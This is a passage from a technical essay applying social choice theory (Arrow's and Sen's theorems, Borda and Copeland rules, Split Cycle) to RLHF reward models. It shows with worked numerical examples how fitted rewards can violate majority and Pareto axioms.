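They also tested the effect on a real reward model, built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. All the responses answered one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 supplied mostly short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to prefer informative answers 70 per cent of the time and concise ones 30 per cent. The researchers trained the reward model on 800 queries and tested it on 1,000 pairs. When each training query contained one answer from each source, the model picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs. When each contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

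If a concise answer wins 30 per cent of the time against one informative answer, Luce's condition implies that it should win one time in eight against three of them (odds of 3 to 21). The simulated raters still chose it about 30 per cent of the time, so the fit had to give it a higher reward. The experiment used a single prompt, simulated raters and a deliberately lopsided mix of answers, so it shows that the failure can occur at a practical scale but not how often it does.

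Standard RLHF on pairs avoids this failure, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but some other methods fail even with pairs. One is inclusive learning, which trains a policy whose probabilities should match the raters' choices. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one idea and there are ten ways to express each idea, the policy expresses the majority's idea 60 per cent of the time. If there are instead a hundred ways to express the minority's idea, the figure drops to 13 per cent. Since there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, such methods are likely to favour long answers.

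### Choosing the query format

Xu and colleagues suggest breaking larger queries into pairs, but warn that this may have other flaws. Whether it works depends on what the raters reported. If they named only a favourite among x₁, x₂ and y, then y beats x₁ in 40 per cent of queries and loses to it in 30 per cent, so the fit still puts y first. If they ranked all three, x₁ beats y 60 per cent of the time, which removes the problem.

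Developers can also fit full rankings directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a loss, used for the Starling models, that treats a ranking as a favourite chosen from the whole set, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. Each step assumes Luce's condition. In this example the fit still favours the majority's outputs, by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the later choices show that most raters put y last. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) extends preference training to favourites and partial rankings from larger sets, and the logit is one of its models. Fitting the logit to single favourites brings back the risk that Xu and colleagues identified.

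Going back to pairs hides correlations between a person's utilities for different outputs, such as when someone who likes "cat" also tends to like "feline". *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis et al., 2025) proves that no amount of pairwise data can identify these correlations. In the pet example, every pair of words splits evenly, just as it would if the three were unrelated. Asking for the best of three does reveal the pattern, because "dog" gets half the choices instead of a third. A developer therefore needs such queries to fit a better model, even though they bias a logit model's estimates. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) similarly concludes that Luce's condition is compelling for independent options but fails for similar ones.

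## Can dominance and independence hold together?

Majority rule satisfies both PO and IIA on the five raters' rankings. It ranks the outputs A, B, C, with B above C as all five raters prefer. It also orders each pair without using information about the third output. But Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can satisfy both axioms on every profile and always return a ranking, unless it copies one rater.

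### Arrow's theorem

Take at least three outputs and any finite number of raters. No rule that turns the raters' rankings into a collective result meets all of these conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule accepts every possible profile.
- **Collective ranking.** The result is always complete, so that any two outputs are either ordered or tied, and transitive, so that if a is at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
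- **PO.** If every rater prefers a to b, the result puts a above b.
- **IIA.** The collective order of a and b depends only on how each rater orders a and b.
- **No dictator.** There is no rater whose preference between two outputs always becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else thinks.

For five raters and three outputs, exactly five of the many possible rules satisfy the first four conditions, and each copies a different rater.

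### The proof

A group of raters is *decisive* if the collective ranking places one output above another whenever all the group's members do, regardless of how the other raters rank them. PO makes the group of all raters decisive, and a dictator is a decisive group of one. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

It relies on the fact that a group which wins one contested pair wins them all. Suppose that in some profile a group ranks a above b, everyone else ranks b above a, and the collective ranking puts a above b. By IIA, the group wins this pair whenever the raters split in this way. Now take any profile in which the group ranks a above a third output c. Move b so that it lies between a and c for the group and at the top for everyone else. Then:

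1. a is above b, because the group wins this split.
2. b is above c, by PO, because every rater now ranks b above c.
3. a is therefore above c, by transitivity.

Only b has moved, so by IIA a was already above c in the original profile. The group therefore decides a over c, whatever the others think. To show that the group also decides c over b, we instead move a between c and b in the group's rankings and to the bottom of everyone else's, then argue in the same way. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, so the group is decisive.

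The five raters' own profile supplies the first split. All five prefer B to C, so B is above C. The collective ranking then either puts A above C or does not. If it does, the three raters who want frankness have beaten the other two on that pair, which makes the three decisive. If it does not, C is at least level with A, so B is above A. Only the two raters prefer B to A, so the two are decisive. (Borda's ranking, B, A, C, puts A above C and B above A. If Borda satisfied IIA, both groups would be decisive, which is impossible because they disagree.)

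The same argument shows that if a decisive group of two or more raters is split in two, one of the parts is decisive. Let the first part rank A ≻ B ≻ C, the second part B ≻ C ≻ A, and all raters outside the group C ≻ A ≻ B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part is decisive, because only that part prefers A to C. Otherwise it must put B above A, and the second part is decisive, because only that part prefers B to A. With five raters, at most four such splits leave a single decisive rater, who is a dictator.

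### Where majority rule fails

Majority rule satisfies PO and IIA and has no dictator, so it must sometimes fail to return a ranking. For example, if three raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2–1. Any two raters are decisive under majority rule, so the proof applies to the first two. By the proof, a ranking would have to put either A above C, which only the first rater prefers, or B above A, which only the second prefers. Majority rule does neither and produces a cycle.

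If a developer picked an output from this cycle by knockout, the order of comparisons would determine the winner. C wins if the first comparison is A against B, A wins if it is B against C, and B wins if it is A against C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow later defended transitivity by arguing that it makes the choice independent of the path.

Cycles are fairly rare with few raters and outputs. Five raters ranking three outputs can produce 7,776 profiles, of which 540 (about 7 per cent) contain a cycle. Real raters don't pick rankings at random, so the proportion in practice could be much lower or higher.

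### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved a theorem that does not depend on IIA or transitivity. Suppose some choices are a person's own business, so that each of two people has at least one pair of options for which the option they like less cannot be chosen. Sen showed that no rule can guarantee this and also satisfy PO on every profile.

For example, suppose an assistant has one violent story and can send it to Pat, to Lee or to nobody. Pat dislikes such stories and ranks nobody ≻ Pat ≻ Lee, because Pat thinks Lee would enjoy it too much. Lee ranks Pat ≻ Lee ≻ nobody, because Lee thinks Pat needs shocking. Pat's preference decides between sending the story to Pat and sending it to nobody, so sending it to Pat is excluded. Lee's preference likewise decides between Lee and nobody, so sending it to nobody is excluded. Both would rather Pat had it than Lee, so PO excludes sending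 it to Lee, and no option is left.

The conflict arises because each person has preferences about what the other reads. If both cared only about their own reading, giving each what they want would satisfy PO as well. A developer who personalises outputs in effect puts individual rights first. Lee then gets the story, though both would prefer Pat to have it. That seems acceptable only if preferences about other people's reading deserve little weight, which is a moral judgement that the theorem does not settle.

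### Do the theorems rule out universally aligned AI?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF. He concludes from Arrow's that no unique voting rule exists for training a model democratically, and he recommends that developers publish the rule they use. He concludes from Sen's that universal alignment through RLHF is impossible and that any model trained this way will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He therefore argues that developers should align models with particular groups instead.

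The advice to publish the rule is sound, since different rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. The conclusion about universal alignment is too strong. Both theorems show that every rule breaks some condition on at least one profile, but not that actual raters produce such a profile or that every user loses out when they do.

Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem does not produce a conflict. Two raters rank three statements about a political party, one as 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 and the other as 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1. Protecting the first rater's preference for 3 over 1 and the second's for 2 over 3 rules out statements 1 and 3 but leaves statement 2, which PO does not exclude. There would be a conflict if the second rater's ranking were 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, because both raters would then prefer 1 to 2 and PO would exclude statement 2 as well.

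Building models for narrower groups does not avoid Arrow's theorem either, because the theorem applies to any group of two or more people. Narrower groups help only if their members' preferences are similar enough to prevent conflicts.

The theorem does constrain standard RLHF in one respect, because a reward model gives every output a number, and numbers always form a complete and transitive ranking. A developer who starts from rankings and wants to avoid the theorem must therefore restrict the allowed profiles, collect more than rankings, weaken IIA or stop using a single reward. Randomising is another option, which a later section examines. Choosing only a winner is not enough by itself, because a similar theorem holds for rules that do so, as Conitzer and colleagues point out.

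### Restricting the profiles

Suppose the outputs lie on a line from frank to vague. A profile is *single-peaked* if each rater has a favourite point on the line and, on each side of it, likes outputs less the farther they are from that point. The five raters fit this description. Three have their peak at A, the frank output, and two have theirs at B. Those two may rank C above A because A and C lie on opposite sides of B.

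The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of raters is odd and the profile is single-peaked, majority rule always returns a ranking, with the median rater's favourite at the top. Here the five favourites are A, A, A, B and B, so the median is A.

Majority preferences cannot form a cycle among three outputs x, y and z, where y lies between x and z. Anyone who prefers x to y has a peak on x's side of y, and so also prefers y to z. If a majority prefers x to y, the same majority prefers y to z and x to z. The same reasoning applies if a majority prefers z to y. If y beats both x and z, there is no cycle.

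With an even number of raters, ties can still break transitivity. One remedy is to add a "phantom" rater with a fixed single-peaked ranking, but whoever chooses that ranking decides how close contests turn out.

The main difficulty is that AI outputs differ in accuracy, length and tone as well as frankness, so one line rarely captures what raters care about. Even on a single line, some people dislike compromise. The third rater in the cycle above, who ranks C ≻ A ≻ B, would rather have a vague answer or a frank one than a mild one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to single-peaked, but a developer can't count on that. Holliday and Kelley (2022), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, make the practical objection that an institution cannot reject everyone's votes whenever they fail a mathematical condition. A developer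 would need a backup rule for those profiles, and Arrow's theorem applies to the two rules combined.

### Using strength of preference

Raters could give scores instead of rankings. Suppose the three raters score A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the other two score B at 10, C at 9 and A at 0. B then wins with 47 points to A's 30. If the three instead give B only 2, A wins by 30 to 26, although no rater's ranking has changed. Adding scores satisfies PO. It also satisfies a form of IIA suited to scores, because the order of A and B depends only on their own scores.

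However, the sum is meaningful only if a point represents the same strength of preference for everyone. If the three raters had used a scale of 0 to 100 and expressed the first set of preferences as 100, 90 and 0, A would have won by 300 to 290. Sen proved that numerical utilities avoid the impossibility only if they are comparable between people. The 0-to-1 rescaling described in the previous section makes the units comparable only by assumption, and it can make the order of two outputs depend on a third.

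Grades need a weaker kind of comparability. Raters might grade each output as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the rule could rank outputs by their median grade. If the three raters call A excellent and B good, while the two call B excellent and A terrible, A's median is excellent and B's is good. With an odd number of raters, median grading satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged this kind of alternative in a 2012 interview. But the raters must mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If their thresholds can differ widely, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

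Median grading can also go against the majority. If five raters grade x at 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 out of 5, and grade y at 1, 4, 1, 2 and 2, three of them prefer y, but x has the higher median.

AI training provides a further reason to collect scores. Suppose one version of a model tells a slightly better joke on one prompt, while another avoids a dangerous medical error on a second prompt. Each version wins one comparison, so even for a single rater, deciding which version is better requires knowing how strong each preference is, which rankings within each prompt don't show. Conitzer and colleagues note that some variants of RLHF already collect scores, and they suggest letting raters give imprecise ones, such as "between 7 and 9". Scores therefore seem the most promising solution, provided the developer can make them comparable and discourage exaggeration.

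### Weakening independence

Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, argue that IIA is wrong for cycles. Suppose three raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ A ≻ C and A ≻ B ≻ C. A beats B 2–1, and there is no reason not to put A first. Now let the second rater move A to the bottom and the third move C to the top. No rater has changed how they rank A against B, so IIA requires A to stay above B. But the profile is now the three-rater cycle, in which the outputs' positions are symmetrical, so a rule that treats all raters equally and all outputs equally has no grounds for preferring any of them.

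A natural response is **weak IIA**, which lets the rule drop a preference but never reverse it. If each rater orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the rule may not rank a above b in one and b above a in the other.

Baigent proved in 1987 that, with at least four outputs, any rule that returns full rankings and satisfies Weak IIA and PO still gives one rater a veto. The result never goes against that rater's preference on any pair. Baigent originally stated the theorem for three or more outputs, and later work corrected the minimum to four. Holliday and Pacuit add that only one rater can have such a veto, so the rule cannot treat raters equally.

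This result is stronger than Arrow's for reward models trained on rankings. If the method satisfies PO and counts raters equally, it must reverse two outputs on some profiles even though no rater has changed their mind about them. The reversals in the previous section were therefore not specific to Borda.

### Giving up the full ranking

Keeping IIA and giving up only the full ranking does not work well either. A developer who only needs to avoid cycles could put a above b when more than (m − 1)/m of the raters agree, where m is the number of outputs. This prevents cycles because fewer than 1/m of the raters would disagree with each step of a cycle, so at least one rater would agree with every step, which is impossible for someone with a ranking. The threshold is 80 per cent for five outputs and 99 per cent for a hundred. Since a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of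 outputs, the rule would end up requiring near-unanimity.

Other rules have a similar problem. Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that if a rule satisfies IIA, avoids cycles, treats outputs alike and never penalises an output for gaining support, then whenever the raters are divided into as many groups as there are outputs, at least one group has a veto. If there are at least as many outputs as raters, some individual rater has a veto.

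Giving up both IIA and the full ranking works better. Holliday and Pacuit's **Split Cycle** rule starts with the majority's verdicts, finds every cycle and discards the win with the smallest margin in each (or all of them, if several are tied). The remaining wins count as defeats, and any undefeated output can win. A profile from Mishra's paper shows how this works. In it, 30 per cent of raters rank A ≻ B ≻ C, 45 per cent rank B ≻ C ≻ A and 25 per cent rank C ≻ A ≻ B:

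| Majority preference | Split | Margin | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55–45 | 10 | discards |
| B over C | 75–25 | 50 | keeps |
| C over A | 70–30 | 40 | keeps |

B is the only undefeated output, so it wins. The five raters' profile has no cycle, so Split Cycle keeps every majority preference and selects A.

Split Cycle satisfies **Coherent IIA**. If a defeats b in one profile, a must also defeat b in any other profile where each rater orders a and b the same way and the majority margins differ only because some margins between other pairs have shrunk or disappeared, or because other outputs have been removed. So if the raters' orderings of a and b stay the same, the defeat can disappear only when conflict among the outputs increases. Holliday and Pacuit prove that Split Cycle declares every defeat declared by any rule that satisfies Coherent IIA and five milder axioms. These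 milder axioms include equal treatment of raters and outputs and the requirement that at least one output is always undefeated.

In outline, the proof starts from a rule that lets a defeat b even though their margin is the smallest in a cycle. Under coherent IIA, we can remove everything outside the cycle and shrink the cycle's other margins to match the smallest. The cycle is then symmetrical, so if a defeats b, every output in it is defeated and none can win.

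Holliday and Kelley generalise this approach in their *advantage-standard model*. The advantage of a over b depends only on how raters order those two outputs, and may be the majority margin. The standard it must exceed depends on the rest of the profile, whereas IIA allows only a fixed standard. Under Split Cycle, the standard is the smallest margin in a cycle containing both outputs, or the largest of these margins if there are several cycles. In the table, A's advantage of 10 over B does not exceed the standard of 10, but C's advantage of 40 over A does.

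A more cautious rule in the same family ranks a above b only if a beats b by majority and every output that beats a also beats b. The strict preferences under this *covering* rule are always transitive, and the rule satisfies PO without giving anyone a veto. In Mishra's profile, though, it ranks none of the three outputs above another.

Neither rule fits easily into standard reward learning. In the table, B defeats C and C defeats A, but B does not defeat A, because most raters prefer A to B. No set of rewards can represent these defeats, since r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A) imply r(B) > r(A). A developer could still set r(B) > r(C) > r(A) and get the right winner, but B would then outrank A even though most raters prefer A. In a profile with the same votes on A and B but no cycle, A would outrank B, and this reversal violates Weak IIA.

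## Which axioms does standard reward learning satisfy when rewards are unrestricted?

By Arrow's theorem, any way of fitting a reward model to rankings must violate PO or IIA on some profile, or copy a single rater. It is easiest to see which axioms the standard method violates under ideal conditions, where raters have compared every pair of outputs for a prompt equally often and the fit can give each output any reward. (Real reward models are more restricted, and the next section examines the consequences.) Under these conditions, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs exactly as the Borda rule does.

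### Why the fit follows Borda

Write p(x, y) for the share of raters who prefer x to y, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) for the logistic function. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

L(r) = −Σ p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(x) is the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y) over all other outputs y. At the minimum this derivative is zero, which gives

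Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the Borda score of x, counting one comparison per opponent, and the right side is the score that the fitted model predicts. The model therefore predicts every output's total score correctly, although its predictions for individual pairs may all be wrong.

We still need to show that a higher total means a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x had tied with itself, turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all outputs y, including x. The function f is the same for every output, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So one output has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

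The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford in 1957. These writers assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data, but the proof does not require that assumption. In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated the theorem for RLHF in a paper on "hidden context", which means anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is.

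For the five raters, the fitted rewards of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C give these predictions:

| | Raters who agree | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **A over B** | 60% | 42% |
| **A over C** | 60% | 78% |
| **B over C** | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong by about 18 percentage points. But A's two figures add up to 120 in both columns, and B's add up to 140 (taking 40 and 58 per cent as B's figures against A). The model can't give B a large enough lead over C without also raising B above A.

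### Which axioms hold

The fit satisfies PO. If every rater prefers a to b, then any rater who prefers b to a third output also prefers a to that output. So a wins at least as many comparisons with third outputs as b does, and it wins every comparison with b.

Like Borda, the fit violates majority consistency, PMC and Condorcet consistency. If the majority ranks three outputs in the order A, B, C, the fit ranks B above A whenever B's margin over C is larger than A's margin over C plus twice A's margin over B. In the example, those margins are 5, 1 and 1 votes, and 5 is larger than 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.

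The failure can be far worse with more outputs. Suppose 89 per cent of raters rank A first and B second among ten outputs, while the other 11 per cent rank B first and A last. B still gets the higher reward, with an average Borda score of 8.11 to A's 8.01. But the fit can never put a Condorcet winner last, because a Condorcet winner wins more than half of its comparisons, while outputs on average win exactly half.

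The fit also violates IIA and menu independence, as Borda does, which is why deleting C put A first in the earlier example. The ranking also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for comparisons between outputs drawn at random from some distribution, so an output's Borda score is its chance of beating another random draw. With the five raters, B leads if vague outputs like C make up more than a fifth of the draws, and A leads if they make up less. A developer whose starting model is rarely vague would therefore train a franker model than one whose starting model is often vague, even with the same raters.

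An and Du suggest that this may help explain why some models seem to give "the safe average" of possible answers. Developers usually attribute this blandness to deliberate safety training, but a loss that rewards broad acceptability could also produce it. The explanation is plausible, but measuring how much each contributes would require an experiment that varies the loss and keeps the safety training fixed.

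### Unequal numbers of comparisons

In practice, developers compare some pairs more often than others. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask which axioms a fitted model satisfies for any set of comparisons. Their results cover a large class of models, including Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. One motivating case is a kidney exchange study in which researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to many people's pooled judgements about which patient should receive a kidney, then used it to prioritise patients. Noothigattu and colleagues call this kind of pooling a "leap of faith" because the model describes a single decision-maker with imprecise perceptions.

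They prove that these models satisfy a version of Pareto efficiency. If a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other output, then a's reward is at least as high as b's. If a's reward were lower, swapping the two rewards would make the data more probable.

This is weaker than PO, since all raters can prefer a to b without the recorded counts meeting the condition. Suppose three raters have the rankings y ≻ x ≻ a ≻ b, x ≻ a ≻ b ≻ y and a ≻ b ≻ y ≻ x, and the developer asks all three to compare only x with a, y with x, and b with y. The first output in each pair wins 2–1. The fitted reward for b is then 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 higher than for a, which predicts that b beats a 89 per cent of the time, although every rater prefers a. Adding one direct comparison of a with b would make their rewards equal, and adding more would give a the higher reward.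 So even with unrestricted rewards, the fit can violate PO if the developer leaves out the comparison between a and b.

The models also satisfy **monotonicity**. Adding a comparison that a wins against b never lowers a's reward relative to any other output, and never raises b's. Noothigattu and colleagues describe this as an incentive to participate, since a rater's answer on a pair can only move that pair's rewards in the intended direction. But the answer can have unintended effects on other pairs. The three raters who want frankness truthfully report that B is better than C, which helps B overtake A.

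PMC fails, as it does with equal counts. In their example, a beats b by 3–2, a beats c by 3–2 and b beats c by 10–1, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts b above a by about 0.32. These results are nearly the same as the five raters', but the developer has compared b with c eleven times instead of five. Whether PMC fails can depend on the counts. With the five raters' shares, B leads only if the developer compares B with C more than a third as often as each of the other two pairs.

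To estimate how often this failure occurs, the researchers drew random win shares for three outputs, each between 50 and 100 per cent, so that the majority ranking was always the same. Bradley–Terry violated PMC in 16.6 per cent of cases and Thurstone–Mosteller in 17.8 per cent. For Bradley–Terry with equal counts, the condition on margins given above implies an exact rate of one in six. Real raters' shares are unlikely to follow this distribution, so these rates mainly show that violations don't require an unusual dataset.

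The models also violate **separability**, which requires that if the fits to two datasets both rank a above c, the fit to the combined data does too. Suppose a beats c by 6–4 and c beats b by 100–1 in one dataset, while a beats c by 6–4 and b beats a by 100–1 in the other. Each fit ranks a above c. In the combined data, the 100–1 results for c over b and b over a outweigh a's 12–8 lead over c, so the fit ranks c first. For Bradley–Terry, this failure occurs only when some pairs are compared more often than others. If each dataset compares all pairs equally often, the fit ranks outputs by total wins, and an output with more wins than another in both datasets also has more in the combined data.

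Noothigattu and colleagues regard neither failure as pathological. They argue that violating PMC lets the model fit a strong preference on one pair by going against a weak majority on another. This defence is reasonable if lopsided votes reflect strong preferences, but a 5–0 vote shows only that five people agree, and each may have only a slight preference.

### One rater for each pair

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF works well despite violating many majority axioms because the violations disappear under the conditions in which developers usually collect data. The paper assumes that exactly one rater compares each pair of outputs, though different raters may judge different pairs, and even one rater's answers may form a cycle. With one rater per pair, every share p(x, y) is 0 or 1, so an output's Borda score is the number of outputs it beats,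 which is its Copeland score. The fit therefore satisfies PMC and Condorcet consistency.

PO still fails in the form they use, which requires a to rank above b if every recorded comparison of the two favours a. When the labels are a over b, b over c and c over a, the fit gives all three the same reward. They add that majority consistency has no clear meaning here, because raters with cyclic preferences may have no first choice.

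Their evidence for the assumption is mainly that a second rater for each comparison would double the expense. They also cite OpenAI's 2022 description of its labelling process, in which a labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. Nine responses give 36 comparisons, so cycles are possible in principle if labellers need not give a consistent ranking. But a labeller who ranks all nine supplies every comparison for that prompt. The "majority" on each pair is then one person, and the theorem implies only that the reward model reproduces that person's ranking.

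The guarantee therefore applies to the recorded labels, not the population's preferences. Suppose the developer independently draws one of the five raters at random to label each pair. B is then the Condorcet winner of the labels 40 per cent of the time and A 36 per cent, and the labels form a cycle the other 24 per cent. So the fit puts A first in only about a third of cases, though a majority of the raters prefer A to both alternatives.

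A real reward model also learns from many prompts. If it treats each type of comment (frank, mild or vague) the same way in every story, then one label on each of a thousand stories has much the same effect as a thousand labels on one story. The shares return to about 60, 60 and 100 per cent, and the fitted rewards again give the Borda ranking.

For these reasons, the theorem probably doesn't explain RLHF's success. A simpler explanation is that raters mostly agree on many tasks, and Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has done well on such tasks. Xiao and colleagues themselves say that satisfying PMC and Condorcet consistency is largely incidental, a by-product of saving money on labels.

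### Fitting to majority verdicts

For developers who can afford several raters per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose a modified loss. It replaces all the answers on a pair with one comparison that the majority's choice wins:

L(r) = −Σ 1[p(x, y) > ½] · log σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The bracket equals 1 if most raters prefer x to y, and 0 otherwise. The earlier proof still works with these rounded shares in place of p. An output's total is now the number of other outputs it beats by majority, so the fit ranks outputs by Copeland score instead of Borda score. For the five raters, the totals change from 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 to 2, 1 and 0, and A moves ahead of B.

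This result and the one-rater theorem both have a technical difficulty when some output wins comparisons but never loses one. Noothigattu and colleagues show that no finite best fit exists in that case, because raising the output's reward always improves the fit. A Condorcet winner in this kind of data never loses. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty, (λ/2) · Σ r(x)², to the loss. This adds λ · r(x) to the right side of the equation for x's total. The right side still increases with r(x), so the order of the rewards still matches the order of the totals.

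When every rater gives a full ranking and there are no tied votes, the two ways of fitting satisfy different axioms:

| | Fit to all answers (Borda) | Fit to majority verdicts (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| **PO** | yes | yes |
| **Majority consistency** | no | yes |
| **PMC** | no | yes |
| **Condorcet consistency** | no | yes |
| **IIA** | no | no |
| **Menu independence** | no | no |
| **Separability** | yes | no |

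Using majority verdicts satisfies more of the listed axioms but discards the size of each majority. Each output wins one contest in the cycle from Mishra's profile in the previous section, so the modified fit gives all three the same reward. The ordinary fit puts B clearly first, as Split Cycle does. Such ties may be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that even with three raters, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) concludes from the same line of work that reward-based training is statistically fragile.

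The method's main limitation, as its inventors acknowledge, is that it needs many more raters and much more data. With one answer per pair, it is identical to ordinary RLHF. Even with five random raters per pair, the majority of those raters would contradict a 60–40 majority in the population about a third of the time, by the same arithmetic as in the jury-theorem example.

It is also unclear how many developers already do this. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments use majority labelling, whereas Xiao and colleagues say that each comparison usually has one rater. Both practices produce one label per pair, so a published dataset may not show whether a label is a majority vote or one person's opinion.

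### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao and colleagues also argue that rankings and winners are the wrong target for a language model, which gives different answers with different probabilities. If three of five raters prefer one of two outputs, always producing it ignores the other two people. They propose three axioms for the probabilities instead:

- **Preference matching.** If some distribution makes the odds between every two outputs equal to the odds that a rater prefers one to the other, the rule must return it. Such a distribution exists only when a Bradley–Terry model fits the shares exactly.
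- **Preference equivalence.** If exchanging two outputs in every ranking gives a profile that is the same apart from the names of the outputs, the two must get equal probability.
- **Group preference matching.** Divide the raters into groups that a Bradley–Terry model can each represent, find the matching distribution for each group, and average these in proportion to the groups' sizes.

They prove that turning fitted rewards into probabilities proportional to exp(r) satisfies the first two axioms but not the third. The five raters split naturally into groups of three and two, so group matching gives A 60 per cent, B 40 per cent and C nothing. Under the fitted rewards, B instead gets the highest probability and C gets 11 per cent.

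The third axiom seems to need repair, however, because the average can depend on how the raters are grouped, although the researchers state that it doesn't. Suppose one rater ranks A ≻ B ≻ C and another ranks C ≻ B ≻ A. As one group, they split evenly on every pair, so each output gets a third. As two groups of one, they give A and C a half each and B nothing. In practice, the researchers suggest approximating the target by each output's share of first places, which avoids the ambiguity but ignores how raters rank the remaining outputs.

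### From reward to policy

The axioms above concern rewards, but users see only the trained policy's outputs. Training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(β · r) and rescales. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda order therefore determines which outputs become more common relative to the starting model, not which are most common after training.

Suppose the starting model produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. With the fitted rewards and β = 1, the trained policy produces A 55 per cent of the time, B 37 per cent and C 8 per cent, even though B has the highest reward. With β = 10, it produces B about 91 per cent of the time. In general, the trained policy produces A more often than B if the starting model produces A more than 1.36 times as often as B when β is 1, or more than 21 times as often when β is 10.

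All five raters prefer the mild answer (B) to the vague one (C), but the trained model may still give C more often. B's reward exceeds C's by 1.55, so this step multiplies the odds of B over C by about 4.7 when β is 1. That is not enough to make B the more frequent answer if the starting model gives C more than 4.7 times as often as B.

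## Why can a trained reward model reverse a unanimous preference?

The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies PO when it can give each output any reward and raters have compared every pair equally often. A real reward model computes rewards from features of the text, so a change that raises one output's reward also changes the rewards of others. Ge and colleagues proved that this restriction is enough to make the fit violate PO. Even with a complete ranking from every rater, the fit can place an output below one that every rater considers worse.

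### Rewards computed from features

In the *linear model*, each output c has a feature vector x, a list of d numbers that describe it. Its reward is the inner product of that vector with a vector of weights θ:

r(c) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses only the weights. This setup resembles a reward model in which a neural network turns the prompt and response into features and a final layer takes their weighted sum. If the developer freezes the network and trains only the final layer, the reward is exactly linear in those features. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call linearity a standard assumption in theoretical work on RLHF. They point out that it is less restrictive than it sounds, because the reward has to be linear only in the chosen features, and a developer can add more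 features.

A reward model with too few features cannot produce most rankings. Suppose the only feature is frankness, and the three outputs the five raters compared have the values 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A positive weight gives the ranking A, B, C and a negative weight gives C, B, A. No weight produces any of the other four rankings, including B, A, C, which the unrestricted fit returned. Fitting the single weight to the same fifteen comparisons gives θ ≈ 0.58, so A now ranks first. If the developer adds the square of frankness as a second feature, the outputs move to (2, 4), (1, 1) and (0, 0). These points do not lie on a line, so the model can produce all six rankings.

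Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the general rule that a linear reward with d features can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 outputs, provided their feature vectors are in general position (for three outputs, not on one line). With more outputs, the share of rankings it can produce shrinks quickly. Six outputs have 720 rankings, but a linear reward with two features can produce at most 30 of them.

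Linear reward models do worst with compromises. Ge and colleagues describe three raters who each have a different favourite but all rank the same output second. That output beats every other by majority, but its feature vector lies in the middle of the others. Because a linear reward is always highest at an extreme point, it cannot rank the compromise first.

To separate this problem from the effect of fitting, Ge and colleagues assume that a linear reward can produce each rater's own ranking. Any single rater's ranking respects every unanimous preference, so at least one available ranking does too. If the fit still violates PO, the cause must be how it chooses among the available rankings.

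### A worked reversal

Take two features, frankness and detail, and three outputs a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two of three raters rank a ≻ b ≻ c, and the third ranks them in reverse.

These outputs do not lie on a line, so the linear fit can reach the same rewards as an unrestricted one. By the equation in the previous section, the predicted total for each output must equal its actual total. Output b wins 2/3 of its comparisons with c and 1/3 of those with a, which add up to 1, so

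σ(r(b) − r(c)) + σ(r(b) − r(a)) = 1.

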